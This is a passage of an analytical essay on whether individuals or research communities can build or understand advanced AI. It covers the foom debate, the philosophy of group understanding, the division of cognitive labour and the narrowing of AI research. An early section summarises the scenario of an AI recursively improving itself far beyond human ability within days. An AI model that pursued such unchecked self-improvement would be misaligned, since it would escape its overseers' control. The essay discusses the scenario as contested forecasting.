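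Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond them. In another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they worked with AI. Both surveys rely on self-reports, but together with the experiments they suggest that AI is increasing how much one person can build faster than how much she understands.

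### Whether a small group could build a very capable AI

Karpathy and Sumner both built on things that already existed. A bolder claim is that one small group could invent an AI more capable than any person. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in a long series of blog posts, mostly from 2008, and in person in 2011. They later published the exchange as a book.

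Yudkowsky's case starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same plan, and evolution had only a few million years to change it, yet only humans can do science. He infers that a few improvements to a design can make it enormously more capable. A small team might find such improvements, and an AI that was good enough at AI research could then improve itself, with each improvement helping it find the next. In this scenario, called "foom", a team could go from an unimpressive program to one far beyond human ability in weeks or even days, with very little computing power.

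Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and many modest innovations. Big insights are rare in the history of technology, and even those usually need many smaller ones to be useful. Groups that trade and copy one another's work therefore tend to outdo a group that makes everything for itself. He praised Cyc during the debate because Lenat had taken seriously how much a mind has to know.

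Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky can point out that 200 lines of code contain the basic algorithm and that nobody had to write the knowledge in by hand, but Hanson can reply that the algorithm does little until it is trained on an enormous amount of text from other people. The comparison with chimpanzees also supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because humans go to the moon using what earlier people worked out, and someone who grew up alone would invent very little of it. The change in brain design may have mattered mainly because it let people learn from one another, which is closer to Hanson's view of where ability comes from.

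In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the small-group view, though he does not expect it to come true through language models. He thinks that intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core", and that the human brain proves such a core exists. He expects an AI built around it to need "frighteningly little training compute" by today's standards.

Byrnes also guesses that once an AI of this new kind has begun to do something impressive, it would take "maybe 0–30 person-years of R&D" to reach a system far better than humans at nearly everything. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast, which he reads as implying millions of person-years. Thirty person-years would be three years' work for ten people, or a whole career for one. Turing estimated that writing his program by hand would take 3,000 person-years.

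The estimate leaves out the work of discovering the new approach, and readers of the post object to this omission. One points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet today's models took many years of research. For example, anyone can now copy microgpt's 200 lines in an afternoon, but nobody could have written them in 1990 because people did not yet know what to write.

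Another objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* is that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if it has one. One reply there is that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments with enough computing power. This makes a discovery somewhat more likely than the long history of failure suggests, but it doesn't favour a small group in particular, because cheap computing helps everyone who is looking.

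### What today's computing costs can settle

Building a model like today's leading ones is out of reach for one person without a great deal of money. According to *nanochat*, a product listing on hunted.space, training the $100 model takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The listing is a weak source, but the figure is plausible because eight H100 chips at full speed could do about three times as many operations in four hours. The leading models take more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models. That threshold is 250,000 times the figure for the $100 model. Reaching it would cost $25 million at nanochat's prices and take about 114 years on nanochat's single machine.

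This limit comes from money more than from the number of designers. A rich enough person could rent the chips, although she would probably need a staff to keep thousands of them running together. The bill also leaves out the cost of failed experiments and data collection.

These are the costs of one method at one time, so they don't prove that every method will be expensive. A leading laboratory built GPT-2 in 2019, and six years later Karpathy could match it for about $290. The price fell because chips, data and training methods improved, and most of those improvements came from people other than Karpathy. One person can therefore catch up with what the field could do some years ago, but falling prices give that person no obvious way to overtake the field.

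*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues that intelligence uses computing power in predictable ways and that progress is largely smooth. If so, a sudden cheap breakthrough is unlikely. A commenter objects that evolution's progress from chimpanzees' abilities to ours does not look smooth. Past trends are good evidence about what the next language model will cost, but weaker evidence about a method nobody has tried, because it has no trend yet.

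Byrnes argues that a method that needs less computing power is possible. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he takes the computation a human brain performs as an upper bound on what an AI of human ability would need. Brains work without a data centre, so this is a reasonable argument about running such an AI. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's design, and the brain's existence doesn't show how long a small group would need to find another design that works as well.

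## Whether a group can understand what none of its members does

A research community might understand a mind that is too large for one person to understand, if each member understood a part. Humphrys, who compared future minds to economies, thought that perhaps nobody would understand them. Even if no individual did, the community might, provided that groups, like people, can understand things.

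### Knowing something through other people

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) asked a similar question about knowledge in *Epistemic Dependence*. He believed many things for which he had no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, but he had good reason to think that somebody else had the evidence. He argued that this made his beliefs rational, even if he could never carry out the research himself, judge its quality or follow its reasoning.

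Such a reason is odd because it does not support the claim itself. The case against smoking gets no stronger when one more person hears that doctors have made it. If B relies on C, who relies on A, somebody at the end of the chain must have the evidence. B can check up on A by asking other experts, but then he depends on them too. Hardwig thought the alternative was worse, because if people could rationally believe only what they had checked, their beliefs would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

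Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from the early 1980s about short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. The experiment took more years of work than one physicist could have put in, and no single author had mastered all the specialities it needed. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

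None of the 99 authors had all the evidence, yet it would be strange to say that nobody knew the result. Hardwig suggested that perhaps each author can know it while lacking most of the evidence, or perhaps the group knows it, and an author is entitled to say "we know" but not "I know". The second option keeps the traditional idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it, but it means that the group, rather than any one person, knows the result.

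The first option is much less attractive for understanding. A physicist can learn a detector's error rate because a colleague tells her what it is. If the colleague tells her only that he understands why the rate is so high, she still can't explain it, predict when it will rise or fix the detector. So if anybody fully understands how the 99 authors got their result, it would have to be the group.

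### Results that no one person can fully justify

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought such results were becoming more common. In *Science beyond individual understanding* (2008), he contrasts them with Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding. Hubble needed an advanced telescope, equipment for analysing starlight and some of Einstein's physics, but one dedicated person could master all of it with years of hard work.

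No one has mastered the whole classification of the finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians worked on the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, which appeared in roughly 500 journal articles between 1955 and 1983. Nielsen expected even a simplified version of the proof to be too much for any single person.

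His other example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which was about to start running. He predicted that if it found the Higgs particle, nobody would be able to say "I understand how we discovered this", as Hubble could have. Understanding the discovery would require knowledge of particle physics, the engineering of the accelerator and its detectors, and complicated statistics. Physicists announced the discovery in 2012.

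Nielsen meant that no individual understands the full justification for these results, the chain of ideas and work that shows they are true. Many people do know what the Higgs particle is, after several years of study. He did not require anyone to memorise routine detail. Nobody has memorised the human genome, but some people understand every technique that biologists used to read it, and he counted that as enough. The classification and the collider are different because they involve too many separate deep ideas for one person to understand.

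A person might also know what each part of an artificial mind does, and roughly how the parts work together, without being able to show that this account is right. Nielsen allowed that one person could understand the collider in broad terms. His examples are good evidence that some justifications are too large for one person, but they don't rule out one person having a useful outline.

Dividing up a justification also makes mistakes harder to see. After 1983, mathematicians found many small gaps in the classification and at least one serious gap, which took two volumes and 1,300 pages to repair. Nielsen compared the danger to a market in which everybody makes the same misjudgement until prices crash. He worried that peer review would work less well when no reviewer could follow all of the work under review.

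### Two accounts of what it takes for a group to understand

Hardwig and Nielsen show why people might want to credit groups with understanding, but not what a group's understanding would consist of. Boyd (2019), in *Group Understanding*, starts with what an individual needs. To understand why a glass shattered, a person must have in mind that it shattered and the reasons it did, such as the hard floor, and must be right about both. The person must also grasp how the reasons bear on the result, which on one popular view means being able to explain it and draw conclusions about similar cases.

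Boyd then compares two accounts. On the deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, whether the group understands does not depend solely on whether its members do.

Boyd challenges the deflationary account with cases in which every member understands but the group seems not to. He imagines two historians, Celine and Tamika. Celine thinks Rome fell because of invasions, and Tamika thinks it fell because of corruption. In the example, either cause would have been enough, so each historian is partly right and understands the event to some degree. But neither accepts the other's explanation. Boyd concludes that the pair does not understand why Rome fell, because they cannot agree on an explanation or a lesson to draw.

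This verdict counts against research communities, which are full of such disagreements. A student who listened to both historians would hear both correct causes and might understand more than either of them. Whether the pair understands seems to depend on whether we expect it to give a single answer.

Another difficulty for the deflationary account is how to count the members' views. Suppose a bridge collapsed because a cable had rusted and a lorry was too heavy, and three engineers investigate. The first accepts only the rust as a cause, the second only the lorry, and the third accepts both. If they vote on each cause separately, each wins by two to one, so the group appears to have the complete explanation. But if they vote on the complete explanation, it loses by two to one. A defender of the account has to say which vote counts and why, though Boyd does not claim that this is impossible.

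The inflationary account avoids both difficulties because it doesn't work by counting members. But it must explain what it would mean for a group to grasp something that none of its members grasps, which Boyd calls the problem of distributed grasping. His answer starts from physical grasping. A man falls into a fast river and a friend throws him a rope. The current is too strong for the friend, so three other people grab the rope and together they pull the man out. There is nothing mysterious about the four of them holding a rope that none of them could have held alone.

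Boyd proposes that a group grasps an explanation when the explanation and its reasons are present somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another for it. To rely on one another in this sense, they must recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal that they could not reach alone. The reliance must be mutual. If one student does a whole group project while the others watch, she understands it but the group does not. In a large laboratory, a member need not rely on everybody directly, as long as her team and the other teams rely on each other.

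Boyd illustrates this with two garages of equally skilled specialist mechanics. In one, the mechanics trust each other and pass each car from the wheel specialist to the brake specialist and so on. In the other, they distrust each other, constantly check each other's work and rarely talk. A car arrives with a strange noise caused by a combination of its brakes and its wheel alignment. He says the first garage could explain the noise and the second could not, even if both garages fixed the car.

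Boyd argues that if anything understands how to fix a whole car, it is the first garage, because no mechanic in it does. This replies to a possible objection that the garage only produces understanding, which then belongs to whoever hears the explanation.

Boyd gives trust too much credit. If the brake specialist and the wheel specialist trust each other, each may pass the car along because their own part looks fine, and nobody notices that the two parts together cause the noise. In the example, the specialists find the cause because they talk to each other. The constant checking that slows the second garage is a strength in a research community, as the gaps in the classification of the simple groups show. The group needs its members to combine their knowledge, and they can do that while doubting one another.

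### Abilities without a group mind

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, defends group understanding differently, by arguing that to understand something is to have enough of the appropriate abilities. Nobody can look into Euclid's mind to see whether he understood geometry, so people judge by what he could do. These abilities include rephrasing an answer and applying it to a new case, so memorising answers is not enough.

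Groups clearly have abilities, but Delarivière wants to know when they belong to the group and not just to its members. He adapts a strategy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to treat something as an agent if one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs, aims and ways of solving problems. He then imagines three groups taking an exam:

- In the Composite Class, people chosen at random each add their own answers. The result is a jumble, and treating the class as one thinker predicts nothing.
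- In the Summative Class, the members put down whatever most of them agree on. The answers now hang together, but "the class believes" is just a shorter way of saying "most members believe".
- On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant plays the role of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet fills in the exam with enormous hands.

Delarivière thinks the planet itself understands the subject, because it does everything the expert would do and there is no simple way to translate its beliefs into those of its inhabitants. He leaves open whether any real group is like this.

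The planet is a poor model for a research community because its inhabitants need not know anything about the subject of the exam, whereas researchers contribute to their field by thinking about it. If the exam were on how minds work, the inhabitants would collectively pass it and still be unable to explain a single answer. People who hope that a community can understand a mind presumably want the understanding to be spread among people who can use it.

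Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, doubts that the usual examples show any thinking by groups. Someone who lifts a piano alone is the agent who lifts it, but when four people lift it together, it doesn't follow that the group is a fifth agent. There are only four people, each helping to lift it. If every joint action created a further agent, two people could never sing a duet, because the pair would count as a third singer.

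Ludwig says the same about joint problem solving. In one kind of experiment, people assemble a radio together, each remembering different steps and knowing whom to ask about the rest. Groups whose members trained together do better than groups whose members trained separately. Some researchers think such a group has a memory of its own. Ludwig replies that the members' own memories and skills, and the way they prompt one another, explain everything the group does.

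Ludwig also imagines a problem that three people solve in succession, each working on it for a lifetime and starting where the last one stopped. The three did solve it, but they were never all alive at the same time, so it is hard to see when the group could have been thinking. Ludwig accepts that a group mind is possible in principle, but he objects to inferring one from the fact that a group achieved what no member could.

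This is a strong objection to group minds, but we can still hope that a community could understand a complex system. Ludwig himself compares the knowledge in a group to the plans of a house, with a separate blueprint for each floor. If each person knows the blueprint for a different floor, they can still build the house, find a leak and explain why the kitchen is under the bathroom, provided they can consult one another. They can explain, predict and repair the same things whether we say that the group understands the house or only that its members do between them.

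### A library, a missing expert and 722 manuscripts

The accounts are easier to judge on cases where part of a group's understanding is missing. Suppose a library contains a correct explanation of every part of some system, but nobody reads the books. All four philosophers should deny that anybody understands the system, because nobody has any of the explanations in mind, nobody relies on anybody else to put them together, and the library has no way to produce answers that aren't already in its books.

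The books are still worth keeping, since someone could learn from them, as the people who revived ELIZA learned from an old printout. But they do not preserve everything. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematical understanding exists mainly in people's minds and in the community that thinks about a subject together, and that papers support it but are secondary. Mathematicians in the same field share habits of thought that they seldom write down, so an outsider may find their papers very hard to follow. Naur had made much the same point about programmers.

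In the second case, a team loses the only engineer who understands a certain component. The deflationary account handles this badly, because it implies no loss if most of her colleagues still have a fair understanding of the system, even though nobody can now repair the component. On Boyd's account there is a loss, because the reasons behind her component are no longer present anywhere in the team. On Delarivière's account, the team has lost an ability, but its members may not notice until the component fails.

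Such losses can happen quickly. Suppose a system has 20 parts, one person understands each, and each person independently has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all 20 stay through the year is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If two people understand each part, the chance that every part still has somebody who understands it rises to about 82%. A community that divides its knowledge with no overlap covers the most parts, but it is also the most likely to lose its understanding of the whole.

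The third case is real. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. The Next Web counted 722. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean can certify such a proof before anyone understands it, but it certifies only the statement as written in Lean, so people still have to check that this is the theorem they meant. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

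In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The computer checked more cases than anyone could check by hand. Nielsen did not consider the proof beyond individual understanding, because mathematicians who knew it regarded the computer's part as routine. People had designed the strategy and knew what the program was checking. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that a proof by an AI may come with no strategy that any human understands. A mathematician who checks it line by line may learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

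They call such a result verified but not understood. Boyd's account implies the same if only people count as members of the group, since no person has the reasons in mind. The implication of Delarivière's account is less clear. If the model can explain its proof in other words, answer questions about it and adapt it to a new problem, it has many of the abilities he asks for, and a group that included the model might understand the theorem.

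The manuscripts need not stay in this condition. If each took a specialist a week to understand, one person would need almost fourteen years to get through them, but a hundred specialists could do it in a little over seven weeks. Each specialist would then understand about seven results and could explain them to the others. A research community is much better than one person at this sort of job, as long as enough people want to do it.

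Thurston's own career suggests they might not. Early on, he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians advised students to stay out because Thurston was settling its open questions. He thought plenty of interesting ones remained. Looking back, he believed other mathematicians had wanted to learn his ways of thinking more than they had wanted further answers. If one fast mathematician could drive people out of a field, a model that produces hundreds of papers at once could plausibly drive out more.

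Zhu and colleagues report that Fields medallists have also warned against treating mathematics as a benchmark for AI, because this can put producing solutions ahead of developing human understanding. In a February 2026 interview with The Atlantic, quoted by Crooked Timber, the Fields medallist Terence Tao compared using AI tools to taking a helicopter to the site, because people reach the solution but miss the journey, which was much of the point.

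### Whether AI makes dependence worse

Scientists already rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that relying on an AI is different. On a widely held view, scientists who rely on colleagues in this way must trust them, and they can trust only people they can hold accountable. If nobody can know what a neural network has learned in training, scientists have no accountable person to trust about it.

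Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anybody to understand it. His example is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured in the laboratory, and use it once they have established that it is reliable. He concludes that dependence on AI poses no new problem for theories of how scientists rely on one another.

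Other philosophers have also defended AI-based science. *Living with Uncertainty*, another reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can be responsible for what their opaque systems do, and that some uncertainty remains even in science done entirely by humans. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) holds that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge even though the principles behind its success remain hidden. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that a scientific community can know something none of the relevant members knows or even believes.

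Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which they regard as an aim of science in its own right. When a scientist depends on a human expert, the expert still has the understanding, and others can question her, dispute what she says and hold her to account. But if scientists depend on an AI result that no human understands, the community's understanding has a gap.

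One objection is that science has always lost understanding. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the specialists who write the software, whereas an AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. Another objection is that insisting on understanding could lead to deaths if an AI found a cure that nobody could explain. Heidari and Mohseni would allow doctors to use the cure after clinical trials, just as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works. They ask only that scientists label such a finding as not yet understood and give priority to explaining it.

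The anaesthesia example partly supports Ortmann, because it shows that people depended on things nobody fully understood long before AI. But Ortmann and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because he asks what justifies scientists in relying on a result, while Heidari and Mohseni ask whether anybody can explain it. A good record can justify relying on a result without enabling anyone to explain it. A community could therefore be justified in believing all 722 manuscripts even if it understood none of them. AI mainly changes the scale, since it can now produce such results much faster than people can study them.

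Heidari and Mohseni defend the aim of durable collective human understanding, which they define as a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works. The community shows this grasp by being able to explain, predict and contest claims. It is "distributed across its members", so nobody needs all of it, and it lasts because they pass it on to newcomers. An AI that understood everything would not help by itself, since the definition covers only what humans grasp.

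Heidari discloses that Anthropic's model Claude suggested the wording of this definition and that she adopted it with minor changes. By the standard she and Mohseni propose, this is no objection to the definition, because what matters is whether they can explain and defend it without Claude.

Zhu and colleagues give a more practical definition, which they explicitly say does not assume a collective mind. A group has collective understanding if its members understand different things that complement one another, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can maintain or renew all this as evidence and membership change. They need not all agree. The two historians could qualify if they examined each other's evidence. The unread library could not, because nobody connects its contents to what people can do. The team that lost its engineer would qualify only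 if somebody could learn her part.

On either definition, a community can understand something that no member fully understands, but each piece must be simple enough for at least one member to grasp, and the members must be able to work out how the pieces fit together. The classification of the simple groups meets the first condition because its proof consists of articles that individual mathematicians wrote and others can read. A trained neural network does not come in such pieces, so researchers must find some before a community can share the work of understanding it.

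## Division of labour in AI research

Researchers who can't yet split a problem into parts can still divide up the methods for solving it. Some can write rules by hand while others train networks, and the field succeeds if either group does. Philosophers use the term "division of cognitive labour" for the way a field distributes its people across problems, methods and specialities. The case for a research community partly depends on this division, because a thousand researchers who all try the same method may do little better than one laboratory.

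### Why sensible researchers may all choose the same method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everybody agrees that any given chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays, and in Kitcher's story they are still working on the problem.

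A made-up example illustrates the problem. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods that succeed or fail independently. With *n* people working on it, the first method succeeds with probability 0.8*n*/(*n* + 1) and the second with probability 0.4*n*/(*n* + 1). Each extra person helps, but less than the one before. Suppose also that the people working on a successful method share the credit equally. The last two columns give each person's expected share.

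| People on each method | Chance that at least one works | Share, first method | Share, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.727 | 0.073 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 0.776 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.788 | 0.089 | 0.133 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.790 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.786 | 0.114 | 0.080 |

The field does best when three of its ten researchers use the second method, even though the first is twice as promising. Researchers will reach this split if they seek credit, but not if they all simply pick the more promising method. When all ten use the first method, each has an expected credit of 0.073, and one who switches can expect 0.2. A second and a third researcher also gain by switching. The split of seven and three is then stable, because a fourth who switched would drop from 0.1 to 0.08, and anyone who returned to the first method would drop to 0.089.

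Kitcher concluded that ambition, which people often blame for distorting science, can distribute researchers across methods better than a pure concern for truth. His calculations keep the algebra simple by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed. In the table, both can succeed, and each group then receives a full prize. If the groups had to share one prize equally in that case, the stable split would be eight and two, and the field's chance of success would barely change.

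Ambition doesn't always divide researchers well between methods. Suppose the second method has no chance of success with fewer than three people. The first person to switch would then expect nothing, so nobody would switch, even though three people who switched together would each expect 0.1. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, whose authority can make the whole field more flexible because she can take her students with her when she changes her mind.

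The model also assumes that everyone knows each method's chances of success. Kitcher defended this assumption as an idealised version of the rough sense that too many people are working on something. But in a young field, researchers often disagree widely about what will work, and this disagreement spreads them across different methods. They need a push towards the less popular method mainly when most of them agree.

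### Whether researchers should talk less

Researchers come to agree partly by reading one another's results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman describes four medical researchers who give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. The two optimists try it, while the others keep using the old treatment, which gives no information about the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials count slightly against it. After all four hear both results, even the most optimistic gives it only a 46% chance. They all stop using it and never discover the mistake. With the odds in Zollman's example, this happens 16% of the time.

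If the researcher keenest on the new treatment had known only her own result, she would still have favoured it, with 56% confidence, and run another trial. Zollman simulated communities with different patterns of communication and found the same effect more generally. Researchers arranged in a circle, who heard only from their two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from one another, but they took much longer.

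*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings, and the benefit mostly disappeared. Zollman had made his two treatments nearly identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In a community of ten, where each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points once the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also small in a larger community. With Zollman's original success rates but 100 researchers, the fully connected community found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The circle always found it, but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

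Researchers benefit from hearing less from one another only when good evidence is scarce. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better for researchers to stubbornly keep testing an unpopular option, or for the field to demand more data before dropping one. They accept Zollman's broader point that a community needs to hold a variety of views for a while. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

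Real research gives some support to the worry about closely connected groups. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) examined published claims about how drugs affect genes. It found that claims were much less likely to replicate if they came from centralised communities, in which a few scientists collaborated on several papers making the same claim. Those scientists tended to use the same methods and cite the same literature. The problem seems to be that their experiments weren't independent, which is a reason to vary the experiments rather than to hide the results.

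AI researchers can find out in days which of two training tricks gives better accuracy, and they lose nothing by sharing the answer immediately. But it may take decades to learn whether an approach can lead to a mind, and early failures are only weak evidence that it can't.

### The long neglect of neural networks

Many researchers gave up on neural networks after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what simple networks cannot do. Interest returned in the 1980s and faded again in the 1990s, when other methods of learning from data worked better, but a minority kept working on neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for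 the runner-up.

Kitcher tells a similar story about continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on drift anyway. Kitcher thought this was good for geology, even if each of them was being unreasonable.

Another hundred people working on neural networks in 1995 might have achieved little, because the network of 2012 needed fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs, and researchers then had neither. The history supports keeping a few researchers on an unpopular method more than it supports dividing them evenly between methods. It also suggests that stubbornness did more than poor communication to keep work on neural networks going, since everybody knew that the method existed.

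After 2012 the field concentrated on fewer methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate AI, cites Bernard Koch and David Peterson's observation that several rivals to deep learning, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and it reliably scores higher when researchers make the networks larger. If scientists can publish in leading journals and conferences only by beating the record, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

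Benchmarks of this kind stop the mechanism in Kitcher's model from working. A researcher who leaves a crowded method gains only if she can earn credit for modest success with the other. If all the credit goes to the highest score, her expected share is close to zero until her method overtakes the leader, which may take many people and many years.

### How concentrated AI research has become

The range of topics in AI research stopped growing well before chatbots became popular. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the range grew as deep learning first spread, then levelled off and may have begun to shrink. Companies worked on a narrower range than universities and focused more on language, vision and the hardware for very large networks.

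Language models have since taken up much more of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year, under 4% of each year's total, had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 did, or 19%. At ACL, the main conference on language, the number of machine translation papers peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

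But the conferences more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. The number of papers on topics other than language models nearly doubled too, from about 8,400 to about 16,100, although some of these papers probably use language models without listing them as a keyword. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew every year from 2017 and was still the most common topic over the whole period at two of the five conferences. Within language-model research, new specialities keep appearing, such as "reasoning", which went from 47 papers to 216 in one year.

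A different measure shows a steadier narrowing. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became more alike almost every year, though slightly more slowly after 2021. In physics and mathematics, similarity hardly changed. Much of the apparent sharp narrowing in biology and medicine after 2022 came from standard passages about licences and author contributions, and most of it disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases.

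None of these measures shows whether the field has narrowed too much. If the second method in the table could never have more than a 5% chance of working, instead of 40%, moving even one person to it would be a mistake. A field is right to concentrate on a method that is far better than its rivals. Deep learning deserves a large share of the researchers, but this doesn't show how few should work on anything else, especially if the goal is to understand minds rather than to raise scores.

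### AI tools and the narrowing of other sciences

Scientists in other fields now have a similar incentive to move towards AI methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

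To compare the range of topics, the researchers used a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then drew equal batches of AI papers and other papers and measured how far each batch spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. They also led to less discussion, since later papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than those citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where people may duplicate one another's work without knowing it. The best explanation they found was that researchers who use AI gather around topics with plenty of data.

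The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, an announcement of the study, states this more strongly, as a 4.63% fall in the topics that scientists study overall. But the figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, although the gap remained when the study compared people whose early careers were similar. The study also left out computer science, so it doesn't directly show how AI researchers divide their own work.

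Even so, it describes the conflict that interested Kitcher, in which a choice that is good for each scientist may be bad for the field. The worry grows if everyone asks the same AI for advice. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated research teams that each face a series of yes-or-no decisions. A team looking for a drug, for example, has to choose a prediction method, an animal to test on and a way to run its clinical trial. The value of one decision can depend on others. The AI can advise on only some of the decisions, and in the basic version it gives every team the same recommendations.

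The AI's uniform advice helped only if the decisions it could handle were largely separate from the rest and the teams consulted it in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations also helped only when the decisions were separable in this way. Advice that took account of each team's other decisions helped in a much wider range of cases.

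The condition is close to Simon's near-decomposability, which laboratories also need to share the work on a mind. The result comes only from a simulation, and researchers have not agreed on how serious the danger is in practice. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that human communities can become uniform without AI, because cautious funders prefer proposals that don't challenge accepted ideas.

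### How many people build a leading model

Work inside a leading AI company is divided differently. Its researchers mostly contribute to one system, and managers decide what goes into it. In this report, such a group is a team, regardless of its size.

Eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. A footnote describes what each did. One proposed the central idea, another worked out important details, and two spent long days on the software. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits about 280 people, grouped by specialities such as training data, computer vision, safety and evaluation. Some had jobs that didn't exist at the scale of the Transformer paper, such as checking that the hardware was calculating correctly or "training run babysitting". Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors.

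These lists show how finely companies divide the work. They are poor evidence of how many people a model needs, because companies differ in whom they credit. The Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 people in its report on DeepSeek-V3, a strong model of late 2024. Working without staff, Karpathy reproduced a model that had been at the frontier six years earlier. The growth of the lists still fits Jones's finding that inventors narrow their specialities and form larger teams as the amount to learn increases. Someone who spends years on hardware faults will depend on colleagues for nearly everything else.

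Researchers at the same company can question one another, but outsiders often cannot question them. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method. Other researchers could test how the model behaved, but they could not repeat the work, look for errors in it or find out which parts of it mattered. DeepSeek published its model's parameters and described the training in detail, so outsiders could check far more, though it did not release the training data.

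Secrecy probably preserves much less variety among AI companies than it did in Zollman's simulations, because companies hide their experiments but not their successes. When one of them releases an impressive product, its rivals learn roughly which approach worked and can copy it. They don't learn what failed, so they may repeat the same failures, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the product succeeded because of the method or the money spent on it. Such a field can converge on an approach as fast as an open one, with much less checking.

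### Small teams and large ones

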